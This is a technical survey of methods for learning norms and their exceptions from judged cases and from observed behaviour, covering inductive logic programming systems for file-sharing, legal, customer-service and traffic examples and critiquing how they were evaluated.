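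Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether a program has learned the right exceptions. Suppose a camera records 1,000 cars at a red light. Twenty are ambulances, which all drive on. The other cars all stop, but the camera misreads the 20 in the left lane as driving on. One learner makes an exception for ambulances and treats the left-lane records as noise, while another makes an exception for the left lane and treats the ambulance records as noise. If the test data come from the same camera and have the same proportions, both programs are 98% accurate.

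With correct test labels, the first program would be 100% accurate and the second 96%. Even that gap would shrink if the ambulances and the misread cars were rarer. A better experiment would vary the size of the exceptions, include both scattered and clustered errors, and report separately how many planted exceptions and how many planted errors received a rule.

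## Which norms have been learned from cases that people judged?

If someone supplies a verdict on each car at the red light, the learner no longer has to infer which drivers had an excuse. Several systems learn or revise norms from such verdicts, which come from a designer, a trainer, a court or, in one system, software agents that object to a rule.

### The rules of a file-sharing network

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that helps a designer correct an existing set of norms. In its example, each member of a network holds some blocks of a file and wants the rest. A member who downloads a block must share one before downloading another, but VIPs can download freely.

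The norms form a logic program about events and the facts that events can start or end, such as a member's permission to download. If a member downloads without permission, the program derives a violation, and the norm stays in force. The violation counts as misuse, which ends the member's power to download, so later attempts have no effect in the network.

The learner receives these rules and a use case, which is a sequence of events with the outcomes that the designer expects. This one contains six downloads. In the fourth, Charlie downloads a block without having shared anything since his last download, and in the sixth, Alice does the same. The designer expects a violation from Alice but not from Charlie, who is a VIP, so the learner treats his download as an exception.

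In the designer's draft, every download ended the member's permission. The method added one negated condition, shown here with simpler names:

```
ends(may_download(X), T) :- downloads(X, T), not vip(X).
```

A VIP's permission now survives the download, so Charlie's second download is no longer a violation.

ILASP looks for the shortest program, while Corapi and colleagues look for the smallest change to an existing program. They measure a change by its number of steps, where each step adds a fact, deletes a rule, or adds or deletes a condition. Changing "birds fly" to "birds fly unless they are penguins" takes one step. A minimal revision produces every expected outcome in the fewest steps. Deleting the rule about permission would also take one step and would excuse Charlie, but it would excuse Alice too, so the exception depends on both verdicts.

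To find the revision, the method first adds `not exception(...)` to each rule that it may change and attaches a switch to each of the rule's existing conditions. ASPAL can then turn conditions off or learn rules for `exception`. Here it learned that VIPs are an exception. The method then added the VIP condition to the original rule with `not` in front and removed the temporary predicates, so `exception` serves as an `ab` predicate only during the search. If ASPAL learns an exception without conditions, the exception always applies, so the method deletes the rule.

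The draft also contained a typo that made one rule apply only when members downloaded from themselves. The first revision found the right exception for VIPs but deleted the condition containing the typo instead of correcting it. The program then treated every member as downloading every available block at every moment, which produced many violations. It still satisfied the use case because the designer had ruled out only a few specific violations. The designer then ruled out all violations except Alice's last one and asked for Alice's misuse to appear. With these changes, the method took 23 seconds to correct the condition and learn the missing rule that a violation counts as misuse.

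Corapi and colleagues prove that the method converges on the intended rules if the designer supplies a complete set of use cases, which they call an ideal case. They demonstrate the method on one use case and do not test it on others. The exception is based on a single download by one VIP, Charlie. If Charlie had also been the only new member, "unless the member is new" would have been an equally small revision, and the designer would have had to choose between the two.

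### Agents that object to a rule

In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023), software agents start the revision themselves while the system is running. The agents explore rooms in a simulated building. When an agent enters a room and observes a violation, it leaves and sends a request to one of two "synthesisers", agents that handle revisions. The request includes what the agent did, what happened and what it had expected.

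The synthesiser collects up to seven successive states of the building, centred on the disputed action, and turns them into examples for XHAIL. The norms are written in InstAL, a language for describing institutions, which compiles to answer set programs. If XHAIL finds a revision of the norms, the other synthesisers vote on it, and an agent called the Oracle makes the final decision by checking the revision against a record of changes it must not accept.

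In one of the four experiments, the original norm made it a violation for a room to hold more agents than its maximum. The agents needed an exception for meetings, and XHAIL learned it:

```
capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y),
    bigger(X,Y), not meeting(L);
```

Each experiment had eight exploring agents and eight runs.

| Fault in the norms | Runs with a successful repair |
|---|---|
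| A rule penalises the first agent to enter a room | 6 of 8 |
| The rule that an arriving agent is in the room is missing | 5 of 8 |
| Overcrowding is a violation even during a meeting | 8 of 8 |
| One rule is unwanted and another has an impossible condition | 8 of 8 |

The failures came from missing information. A synthesiser sees only the agents it is responsible for, so it may not know what happened immediately after the disputed action. In two runs of the first experiment, XHAIL found no revision. In the second, some searches never finished, and the researchers had to stop three runs by hand.

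Missing information also affected the experiment with meetings. Some searches proposed deleting the capacity rule, and the Oracle rejected those proposals. The Oracle matters because the agents can't tell an unjustified rule from an inconvenient one, and they treat every violation they observe as a fault in the norms. The vote doesn't correct this bias, because a synthesiser approves a revision if it would let its own agents complete the disputed action, and deleting a prohibition usually does. In these experiments there was only one other synthesiser, so a single vote made a majority. The agents' complaints showed that something had to change, but the Oracle's record kept the capacity limit in force outside meetings.

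### Replies to customers

Company codes of conduct require employees to be honest, accurate and discreet, but rarely contain detailed rules for particular conversations. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, propose learning these rules from judged examples. They use answer set programs because they regard ethical rules as defaults. They apply the approach to a program that checks replies in a customer-service chat.

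In one scenario, a customer asks about a product and the employee answers that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, label this reply and two others as unethical, and two more as acceptable. From these five examples, XHAIL learned that a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan, unless the slogan is relevant:

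```
unethical(X) :- sensitiveSlogan(X), not relevant(X), answer(X).
```

The rule has the form of a default with an exception, and a later prototype applies it that way. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) shows that the prototype labels a slogan unethical when it has no information about relevance, and removes the label when someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant.

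However, the five examples don't support the exception. All three unethical replies contain a slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable replies contain no slogan and are relevant, so either "slogans are unethical" or "irrelevant replies are unethical" would fit all five. Since XHAIL prefers rules with fewer conditions, it should have dropped one of the two conditions, and the paper doesn't explain why it kept both. A relevant slogan and an irrelevant remark without a slogan, both judged acceptable, would have justified the longer rule.

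XHAIL also learned from the slogan scenario combined with two new ones. In one, an employee tells a client about another client without checking that the listener is authorised to know. In the other, an employee truthfully says that a competitor uses poor materials. XHAIL learned one rule for each of the three scenarios. The confidentiality rule contains `not authorized`, so authorisation is an exception to it. As printed, this rule forbids telling clients about themselves, presumably because of a misprint in the variables.

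XHAIL must relearn its rules from all the examples whenever a new one arrives. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, therefore switched to ILED, which revises its current rules one case at a time. A trainer supplied six cases with verdicts. The first was an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer judged it unethical, and ILED learned the rule that every answer is unethical. The trainer accepted the second, a claim with supporting evidence, so ILED narrowed the rule to answers without such evidence. Later cases led to a rule against spreading false beliefs.

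The condition in the rule about evidence, `not_SupportEvidence`, is an ordinary predicate with "not" in its name, so the rule isn't a default with an exception. It applies only if the trainer states that evidence is lacking. With negation as failure, the program would classify any claim as unethical if it found no evidence for it.

In the 2021 prototype, a human expert labels a case whenever no verdict follows from the existing rules, and ILED learns a rule from the label. Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on "a very small set of examples".

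Dyoub and colleagues contrast their approach with MedEthEx and EthEl, two earlier systems that used ILP to learn which of two actions is ethically preferable. In a typical case, a patient refuses a recommended treatment, and the choice is between accepting the refusal and trying to change the patient's mind. The training data include the right action and, for each action, ratings from −2 to 2 of how far it satisfies or violates each duty. In these systems one duty outweighs another, as with ILASP's weak constraints, rather than having exceptions added to it. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure duties on such a scale, and their own examples need only facts and a verdict.

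### Exceptions from past judgments

Courts also judge cases, and a later case can reveal an exception that the written law doesn't mention. *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP* (Athakravi, Law and colleagues, 2015) converts past cases into a default with nested exceptions. It describes each case by a set of factors and a verdict. In its example, the question is whether a seller has deprived a buyer of what the contract promised.

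| Factors | Has the seller deprived the buyer? |
|---|---|
| None | No (default) |
| Delivered on time | No |
| Delivered on time, goods damaged | Yes |
| Delivered on time, goods damaged, damage repairable, buyer set a time for repair, goods repaired in time | No |

The method looks for pairs of cases with opposite verdicts in which one case has all the factors of the other and some more. The additional factors become the exception. With more readable names, the result is:

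```
not_deprived :- not ab0.
ab0 :- on_time, damaged, not ab1.
ab1 :- repairable, repair_time_set, repaired_in_time.
```

Suppose the damage is repairable and the buyer sets a time, but the seller misses it. Then `ab1` fails, `ab0` holds, and the program concludes that the seller has deprived the buyer, which seems sensible.

The program wrongly decides in favour of the seller when the goods arrive both late and damaged. It treats damage as an exception only together with `on_time`, so it falls back on the default. It learned this condition because the goods were also delivered on time in the only case with unrepaired damage, and the method uses every additional factor, whether or not it matters. Another judged case, with damage as its only factor, would correct the mistake.

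A learner that looks for the shortest program would avoid this mistake but could make another. ILASP, for example, could drop `on_time` and still fit all four cases. It would also need only one of the three factors in `ab1`, and `repairable` would fit the data as well as `repaired_in_time`. If it chose `repairable`, a seller who never repaired the goods would win. Four verdicts are too few to show which factors a court considered important, so both methods have to rely on a general preference about rules.

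### Articles of the Italian Criminal Code

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, combine written law with learned rules. They translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into answer set programs by hand, including articles on theft, robbery, beatings and personal injury. Some of the articles contain exceptions. For instance, taking an object by snatching it is snatch theft unless the thief is violent towards the person, in which case it is robbery:

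```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

The researchers wrote this exception by hand. ILASP learned additional rules from past judgments, which the researchers also encoded by hand as facts about what happened and what the court decided. They used about 22 judgments for each group of articles, and 70 for the largest group. Under one learned rule, a person who slaps someone else causes them damage.

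Past judgments don't bind Italian courts, so XAI-LAW marks any conclusion that depends on a learned rule. A user can then see whether an outcome follows from the legal code alone or also from earlier decisions. The program can display the facts and rules behind each conclusion. Dovier and colleagues recommend it as an aid to judges, not as a replacement for them.

For some groups of articles, ILASP had very little left to discover because the researchers had written out the candidate rules. Its hypothesis space for theft and robbery consisted of 11 such rules. For beatings and personal injury, the researchers tried both a handwritten list of 21 rules and mode declarations that generated 93,996. Learning took a quarter of a second with the list and about nine minutes with the mode declarations. Mode declarations would have exceeded the computer's memory for theft and robbery and for the largest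 group. The rule about slapping is one of the paper's examples of a handwritten candidate, so ILASP only had to select it in that version of the task.

The exceptions that Dovier and colleagues describe are all handwritten. When a known case shows that the encoded law is too strict, they add a condition such as `not exception(...)`. ILASP could in principle learn such conditions, but the paper gives no example of this.

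### What the tests measured

None of these papers reports how often the learned rules agree with verdicts that the learner has not seen. Athakravi and colleagues measured running times, as did Dovier and colleagues. Morris-Martin and colleagues came closest to reporting a success rate. They ran their system repeatedly and measured how often it repaired a fault they had planted, but not whether the repaired norms give the right answer in new situations.

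The datasets are also too small to estimate error rates precisely. If a set of rules got all of 22 new judgments right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 13% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dyoub and colleagues say that a lack of data and of objective criteria for judging moral machines hinders progress in their field, and they set up a website to collect examples. In law, *Legal Rule Induction* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) still describes learning rules from judicial decisions as understudied.

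A larger test would need care with how people encode the cases, because someone who translates a judgment into facts has usually read the verdict and the judge's reasons. If the judge excused an ambulance driver because the siren was on, the encoder will record the siren but probably not the colour of the ambulance. The learner then gets a description that contains the relevant factor and few irrelevant ones, which makes the exception much easier to find. Someone who doesn't know the outcome would have to encode the new cases for the test of the rules to be fair.

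The smaller demonstrations included the same kind of help. The file-sharing program already contained the predicate `isVIP`, the building example had `meeting`, and the mode declarations for customer service included relevance. People decided which cases were acceptable and also supplied the terms needed to explain why. The learner connected those judgements to the terms and put the condition in the right rule. This is useful when a designer has many interacting rules to maintain, but it is much easier than finding the exceptions in a record of behaviour.

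### When the judges disagree

Verdicts help a learner only if they are consistent. Corapi and colleagues require a revision to satisfy every use case, so no revision would work if two designers gave opposite verdicts on identical events. If the events differed in some recorded detail, the method could turn that detail into an exception, because it can't treat a use case as mistaken. Corapi and colleagues suggest attaching levels of confidence to use cases in future work. Athakravi and colleagues assume that cases with the same factors always have the same verdict, and also leave inconsistent cases to future work.

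Dyoub and colleagues rely on one trainer at a time. They think competent judges or ethicists should determine the rules, or that a consensus of ethicists should approve them, but they don't describe what the learner should do if there is no consensus. In the simulated building, a majority vote settles disagreements between synthesisers, but the Oracle can veto the result.

Dovier and colleagues had to handle conflicting court rulings. In 2008, a higher court classified neck pain as an illness, but in 2022 a court in Bari ruled that it is merely pain. The classification determines whether the offender is guilty of causing personal injury. Italian lawyers have principles for resolving such disagreements, but here the principles conflict, because one favours the more recent ruling and another favours the higher court. The researchers therefore added a rule that reports a contradiction when both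 classifications apply, so that a person can decide.

Without such a rule, the learned rules might not show the conflict. With equal penalties, ILASP could learn the more common view and treat the other rulings as noise. If the facts included the court's location, it could also learn that neck pain is an illness except in Bari. This exception would fit the verdicts and might predict the next one, but it would reflect a difference between judges rather than injuries.

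In another case, the thief had injured the victim, so the facts met the code's definition of robbery, but the court convicted the thief of snatch theft. The program reports this as a contradiction too. The court may have recognised an exception that the article doesn't state, or it may have misapplied the article. The learner has the same difficulty classifying this counterexample as it had with the cars at the red light.

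## Can norms and their exceptions be learned from behaviour alone?

Most records of behaviour contain no verdicts. The camera at the red light shows only who drove on, and a learner can turn its record into a default with exceptions. But the learner can't tell from the record which exceptions are exemptions, because a default about behaviour and a norm make different claims about the same cars:

```
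stops(X)     :- at_red(X), not ab(X).

must_stop(X) :- at_red(X), not ab(X).
violation(X) :- must_stop(X), drives_on(X).
```

The rule for `stops` describes what cars do. If an ordinary car drives on, the rule's conclusion about it is false, so the learner has to add an exception or accept an error. The rule for `must_stop` expresses a norm. If the same car drives on, the program concludes that the car has violated the norm, and all the rules remain correct. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes compliance with a norm, which is a yes-or-no question, from the norm itself, which can lose its force when a new norm overrides it.

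A norm is hard to learn from behaviour alone because people can break it, so the norm by itself doesn't predict what they will do. For example, camera footage in which no driver honks at a red light is consistent with a rule that every driver must honk, if every driver broke the rule. A learner therefore needs either an assumption about how norms affect behaviour or evidence other than the behaviour.

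### Four reasons to drive on

The predicate `ab` can cover at least four kinds of vehicle that drive through a red light:

| Vehicles | Why they drive on | Did the driver have a duty to stop? | Is the driver to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances | The law permits it | No | No |
| Cars with failed brakes | The driver can't stop | Yes | No |
| Cars in the way of a fire engine | Making room for it matters more | Yes, but a stronger duty overrides it | No |
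| Taxis | Taxi drivers in this town ignore the light | Yes | Yes |

If equal numbers of taxis and cars with failed brakes ran the light, the learner would have the same evidence for each exception, as with taxis and ambulances. A learner that required more cases before accepting an exception would accept the one for taxis first, because taxis run the light far more often than brakes fail.

The differences matter to anyone who uses the program to decide what to do. An ambulance driver can plan a route through several red lights. A driver with faulty brakes should have them repaired before the next trip, and a taxi driver should stop at red lights.

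Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, build the distinction into the instructions for an agent that plays Pac-Man. Suppose the agent must do $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$ holds, but has permission not to if $\gamma$ holds as well. The agent receives one condition for violations and another for exceptions:

$$\text{violation: } \Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha) \qquad \text{exception: } \Diamond(\beta \wedge \gamma \wedge \neg\alpha)$$

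The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point". In the traffic light example, $\beta$ stands for a red light, $\alpha$ for stopping and $\gamma$ for being an ambulance. Any record that satisfies the exception condition also satisfies the violation condition, so the behaviour can't show that $\gamma$ is an exemption. In this system, the designers supply that information.

### Rules for agents without norms

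ILASP can find regularities even where there are no norms. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) used it to describe the policies of trained agents, meaning how they choose an action in each situation. Each step of an agent's record became an ILASP example, with what the agent observed as the context, the action it took as the inclusion, and the other available actions as the exclusions.

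In one experiment, two agents in a simulated warehouse earned a reward for each requested shelf they delivered. ILASP learned, for instance, that an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. The agents were only trying to earn rewards, but this rule could be mistaken for a workplace regulation.

The rules were also incomplete. By the end of training, they implied the action that the agent took in just under 30% of cases, up from about 8% at the start. This measure overstates how well the rules matched the agent's behaviour, because it doesn't count the times when they implied an action that the agent didn't take.

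In another experiment, an agent tried to reach a target that two others were guarding. After some training, the agent rarely moved up or down, because the target and a decoy usually lay side by side. An observer who assumed that actions the agent didn't take were forbidden might conclude that it wasn't allowed to move up or down.

### Evidence besides the act

The consequences of driving on can be more informative than the act itself. If the police fine taxi drivers but not ambulance drivers, the learner has a reason to treat the two groups differently. How strong that reason is depends on how often the police catch violators. If they catch half, six violators would all escape a fine with probability 1 in 64, so six ambulances without fines are good evidence of an exemption. If they catch only one in twenty, all six would escape about 74% of the time, so the lack of fines is weak evidence.

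Apologies and explanations help with the other cases. A driver who apologises accepts that the duty applied, and one who shows a repair bill for the brakes is asking for an excuse rather than claiming an exemption. But people can lie about their reasons, and a taxi driver may blame the brakes too. A traffic lawyer could correct the learned rule directly, but only after looking at the case.

A stated rule can establish an exception before anyone acts on it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that, in its logic, a prohibition gains an exception when somebody later states a narrower permission or obligation. If a town bans all vehicles from passing a red light and then permits ambulances to do so, ambulances are exempt even if none has ever used the permission. If the general ban came second, it would cancel the permission. A learner that only observes traffic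 has no access to either statement.

Most existing methods rely on weaker evidence. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, reviews about 35 approaches to "norm mining", the extraction of norms from behaviour or text. A common approach treats a behaviour as a potential norm once agents have repeated it often enough. Alcaraz calls these descriptive norms, which emerge from what agents do, as opposed to injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. Some methods also search the record for sanctions.

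Alcaraz points out that passive observers may miss prohibitions, because if everybody complies, they never see the forbidden act. Learners that experiment can discover a prohibition, but only by breaking it. Learning from text avoids both problems when people write about their norms. One tool in the review extracts norms from software developers' bug reports with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74.

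### Assuming that everyone complies

A learner whose only evidence is behaviour can assume that the people it observes follow the norms. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) makes this assumption in its strongest form. Its learner observes shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If every shopper takes the same action in a given situation, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If shoppers take different actions, it treats each of them as permitted. It treats all unobserved actions as forbidden.

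The learner used 1,000 walks to the shopping baskets to derive an obligatory move for 278 of 349 squares on the supermarket floor. An agent that used these obligations reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well.

But no norm requires a shopper in the middle of an aisle to turn left. The demonstrator was a program that Scheutz and Little had trained to reach the baskets quickly without breaking norms, so many of the "obligations" probably just describe its route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner labels obligatory might only be the best one.

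At the red light, this method would classify driving on as obligatory for ambulances if all six drove on, and as optional if one waited. It would treat taxis the same way. If the learner couldn't tell vehicles apart, a single ambulance driving on would be enough to make driving on permissible for everyone.

### Assuming that most people comply

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, use a weaker assumption, that everyone shares a set of norms and mostly complies with them while pursuing their own interests. Their learner estimates what an agent would do with and without a particular norm, then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

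$$\frac{P(\text{norm} \mid \text{act})}{P(\text{no norm} \mid \text{act})} = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{norm})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{no norm})} \times \frac{P(\text{norm})}{P(\text{no norm})}$$

Suppose drivers in a hurry would stop at an empty junction 20% of the time without a norm of stopping and 90% of the time with one. Each observed stop multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 4.5. A learner that starts by giving the norm a 5% probability reaches about 96% after four drivers have stopped. If a fifth drives on, the odds shrink by a factor of eight and the probability falls to 73%, so the learner can tolerate some violations.

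The assumption gives the learner a way to tell norms from habits. Nearly everyone opens an umbrella in the rain, but they would do so without a norm, so the behaviour is weak evidence of one. People giving up an advantage is much stronger evidence. Assuming that the norms are shared also saves the learner a great deal of work, because it doesn't have to infer what each agent believes about them.

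Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated orchard, where agents collect apples and must keep a river clean so that the apples regrow. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. A newcomer watched them and had to identify the norms from a list of 68 candidates. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from punishment without a model of the world can need millions of steps.

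The newcomer also learned many norms that weren't in force. After 75 steps, its precision was 0.47 and its recall 0.25. After 300 steps, recall had risen to 0.83 but precision had fallen to 0.32. Judging by these averages, it ended up with about 13 norms, roughly nine of them wrong. Some of these errors are harmless, because a duty to clean the river when it is over 30% polluted implies the same duty at 40%. Others are real mistakes, such as the conclusion that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it seldom got that dirty and nobody had much chance to break this supposed norm.

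The opposite mistake occurred with a norm that was hard to keep. One agent was required to pay apples to the river's cleaner but often had to chase the cleaner to do so. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. An observer who sees only the missing payments can't easily distinguish an agent who can't catch the cleaner from one who owes nothing.

In a further experiment, three agents started without any shared norms, tried out possible ones and learned from each other's behaviour. They converged on a common set, but many of its norms were "silly", meaning that they served no purpose. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) reports that simulated medical staff mostly avoided such norms when they had some external regulation. The staff believed most strongly in the core clinical protocols.

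Assuming general compliance doesn't help the learner tell the ambulances from the taxis. Both groups lower its belief that all vehicles must stop. If its list of candidate norms included "all vehicles except ambulances must stop" and "all vehicles except taxis must stop", six ambulances that didn't stop would support the first exactly as much as six such taxis would support the second. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also can't learn an exception that isn't on its list.

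### Symplex and the pothole

The Symplex system (Deane and Ray, 2025) likewise learns from actions that would help achieve a goal but that people avoid. A reinforcement learner first looks for the best way to reach its goal. If it settles on an action that never appears in expert demonstrations, Symplex treats the action as a norm violation. An ILP system called ACUITY then generalises from that action to a rule. The reinforcement learner receives a penalty for everything the rule covers, and the cycle repeats.

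In a traffic simulation, Symplex learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on red. With more readable variable names, the rules are:

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,X,Y), go(A,D), move(X,Y,D,X2,Y2),
              not onRoad(X2,Y2).
invalid(A) :- at(A,X,Y), go(A,D), atJunction(X,Y,D),
              traffic_light(A,red).
```

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) had already combined ILP and reinforcement learning to extract rules from human behaviour, in a traffic simulator and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Deane and Ray object that existing methods of this kind treat every learned rule as absolute. For example, a car that is forbidden to leave the road can't reach its goal if a pothole blocks the way.

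Symplex solves this problem with penalties of different sizes. Deane and Ray added demonstrations in which experts drove around a pothole, and Symplex learned a new rule against driving into it. New rules carry larger penalties than old ones, so the car left the road, incurring the smaller penalty, and continued on its way.

Deane and Ray describe this as learning an exception, but the rule about the road still applies, and a more important rule outweighs it, as with ILASP's weak constraints. This approach suits a driver who makes room for a fire engine, but not a driver who is exempt from the rule. An ambulance that incurred a penalty at every red light might take a longer route to avoid the lights, even though it was allowed to drive through them.

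The ranking of the rules also depends on the order in which Symplex learned them. If it had learned about the pothole before the edge of the road, leaving the road would have carried the larger penalty, and the car might have driven into the pothole. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a fuller paper by Deane and Ray, presents weighted constraints as a way to handle social norms that may conflict.

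ACUITY can also learn a proper exception with human help. A user can reject the rule about staying on the road, or supply an example with a pothole, which leads ACUITY to search for a rule that mentions potholes. The user thus provides the information that the demonstrations lack. The Symplex paper describes this option and demonstrates the automatic version on a single pothole, without reporting success rates.

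*Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, Deane's doctoral thesis on Symplex, describes the learned constraints as user preferences. The method works the same way for preferences and norms, so it can't distinguish between them. An expert who dislikes motorways would give the same demonstrations as one whose vehicle is legally banned from them.

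### A few well-chosen questions

Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023), in *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, use simulated behaviour to decide which cases a person should judge, rather than trying to infer norms from behaviour alone. Their program starts with the explicit rules of a system and searches for the most profitable plan they allow. It then generates variations on the plan, and a legal expert judges some of them. The program uses these judgements to formulate a new rule that prohibits the bad plans, and repeats the search.

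The test used a grid of 64 squares, some of which the agent was not supposed to enter, though it didn't know which. The agent found the shortest path to its goal and made 50 trips along it, taking a random step 10% of the time to explore the surroundings. In each round, the program asked about five squares, preferring those whose estimated status was most uncertain, and estimated the status of others from their neighbours. Finally, it fitted a rectangle around the squares that seemed forbidden and blocked the whole rectangle.

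Within three rounds, using at most 15 answers, the program usually covered a significant part of the forbidden area. In the run that Fratrič and colleagues show, it missed a few forbidden squares, but a path through them no longer offered any advantage. The method sometimes failed when it queried uninformative squares. The researchers also helped it by choosing rectangles, because they knew that the forbidden regions were rectangular. A rectangle cannot represent an exception, so the program would treat a permitted square inside one as forbidden.

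Their other example shows why exceptions are difficult here. The "Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich" was a tax scheme, legal until 2015, in which a company passed royalties through subsidiaries in several countries to avoid tax. Fratrič and colleagues write it as 11 steps and treat it as the kind of behaviour that a new norm should prohibit. Adding a dummy company to the chain leaves the scheme unacceptable. Adding a direct licence from the parent company to its Portuguese subsidiary makes it acceptable, because the company then pays tax on the royalties. As a default with an exception:

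```
prohibited(P) :- royalty_scheme(P), not ab(P).
ab(P)         :- direct_licence(P).
```

Fratrič and colleagues discuss this example but do not learn a rule from it. A learner that assumes similar plans have the same status could easily miss the exception, since a single step separates an acceptable plan from a prohibited one. They consider this reliance on similarity the main weakness of their framework. The framework also assumes that the expert's rulings are consistent and works for only one agent at a time.

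This method doesn't depend on how many people use a scheme. It can be used to ask about a plan that nobody has tried yet, whereas a method that counts cases would work only once the plan became common. It would also handle the taxis and ambulances correctly if the questions included one of each.

### Reasons that defeat or restore a norm

Alcaraz uses an existing norm mining method to find the norms, then a new algorithm called ARIA to learn when exceptions to each norm apply. ARIA represents a decision as a graph of arguments. One argument stands for the decision, and the others stand for facts about the case. An argument can attack another, and an argument holds if each of its attackers is defeated by an argument that holds. A fact can therefore defeat a norm, and a second fact can defeat the first and restore the norm, so the graph can represent exceptions to exceptions.

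The search starts with the decision alone and adds one attack at a time. ARIA ranks graphs by their number of wrong predictions, fewest first, and breaks ties in favour of fewer attacks.

Alcaraz tested ARIA on 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The learned graph predicted 98.4% of the decisions in the test data. In one case, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The graph favours the two because their legal crossing outweighs the other group's larger number, and the groups do not differ in their number of children in a way that would change the result.

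ARIA also did well on six ordinary datasets, averaging 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine. The lead comes entirely from a heart disease dataset on which the support vector machine scored only 58%. On the other five, ARIA's average was about two points lower.

Respondents to the Moral Machine say what the car should do, so its data are closer to judgements than to a record of how people drive. ARIA learns only whether somebody took a particular action. From the camera's record, it could infer a rule that exempts taxis from the duty to stop.

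Even a correct exception can mislead a learner if people deliberately create the conditions for it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside. Similarly, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts but may eat an adjacent orange one to protect himself. Eating ghosts also earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ones.

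A record of who was outside with a dog doesn't show who adopted the dog in order to go out. Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance therefore depends on the agent's goals and on whether it could have reached them without triggering the exception, so a learner would need to know both.

### Deadlines, sequences and duties to make amends

Many norms apply over time rather than at a single moment. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish duties to keep something true until a deadline from duties to achieve something before a deadline. They also include duties that arise only when somebody has broken another norm. Their agent can learn to follow such norms, but its designers have to write them.

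Deadlines are difficult to infer from behaviour. Until a deadline passes, somebody who hasn't acted has neither complied with the norm nor broken it. If everyone pays a bill within a week, the record fits a ten-day deadline as well as a thirty-day one. The norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard have deadlines, such as cleaning a polluted river within 20 steps, but the learner only has to choose norms from a list. Alcaraz's review cites a proof that it is NP-complete to find even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly classifies a set of records.

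Duties that take time to fulfil can also disappear from the behaviour that learners observe. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced their agents one by one with newcomers, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, whereas obligations often died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. One likely reason is that the agents reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow and often abandoned obligations before fulfilling them, which left newcomers few completed examples to learn from.

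Scheutz and Little's learner compared two shopping trips and inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave, in that order. Only the duty to pay corresponds closely to one of the simulation's 12 norms, which forbids leaving with unpaid food, and the rest describes how people shop. Paying before leaving matters more than getting a basket first, but the learner cannot detect that difference.

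The other learners' rules mostly concern one step at a time. Symplex's rules about roads and junctions refer only to the current position and action. On Fratrič and colleagues' grid, a path is unacceptable if it enters a forbidden square, whatever happened earlier. Veronese and colleagues leave rules about sequences to future work.

Duties that arise from a violation cause a further problem, because the learner must have recognised the violation:

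```
must_pay_fine(X) :- violation(X).
```

If the learner has made taxis an exception to `must_stop`, the program no longer derives any violations by taxi drivers, so it can't explain the fines they pay. A learner could use those fines to correct its mistake, although none of these learners does. Taxi drivers pay fines after driving through a red light and ambulance drivers don't, which suggests that only the taxi drivers broke a norm.
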